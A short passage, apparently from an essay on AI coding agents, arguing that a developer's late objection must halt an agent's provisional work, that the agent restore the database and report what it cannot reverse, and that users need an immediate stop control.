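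Finally, a late "no" must stop the work. If the developer objects at half past ten, the agent should stop at once, restore the database and tell her what it couldn't reverse. Codex delivers answers to its non-blocking questions in a later turn, so an objection sent that way might arrive after the agent has made several more changes. The user needs a separate, immediate stop control. Like a provisional building permit, the arrangement protects her only while someone can still undo the work. The agent should therefore keep everything that depends on the assumption separate until she has had a chance to review it.
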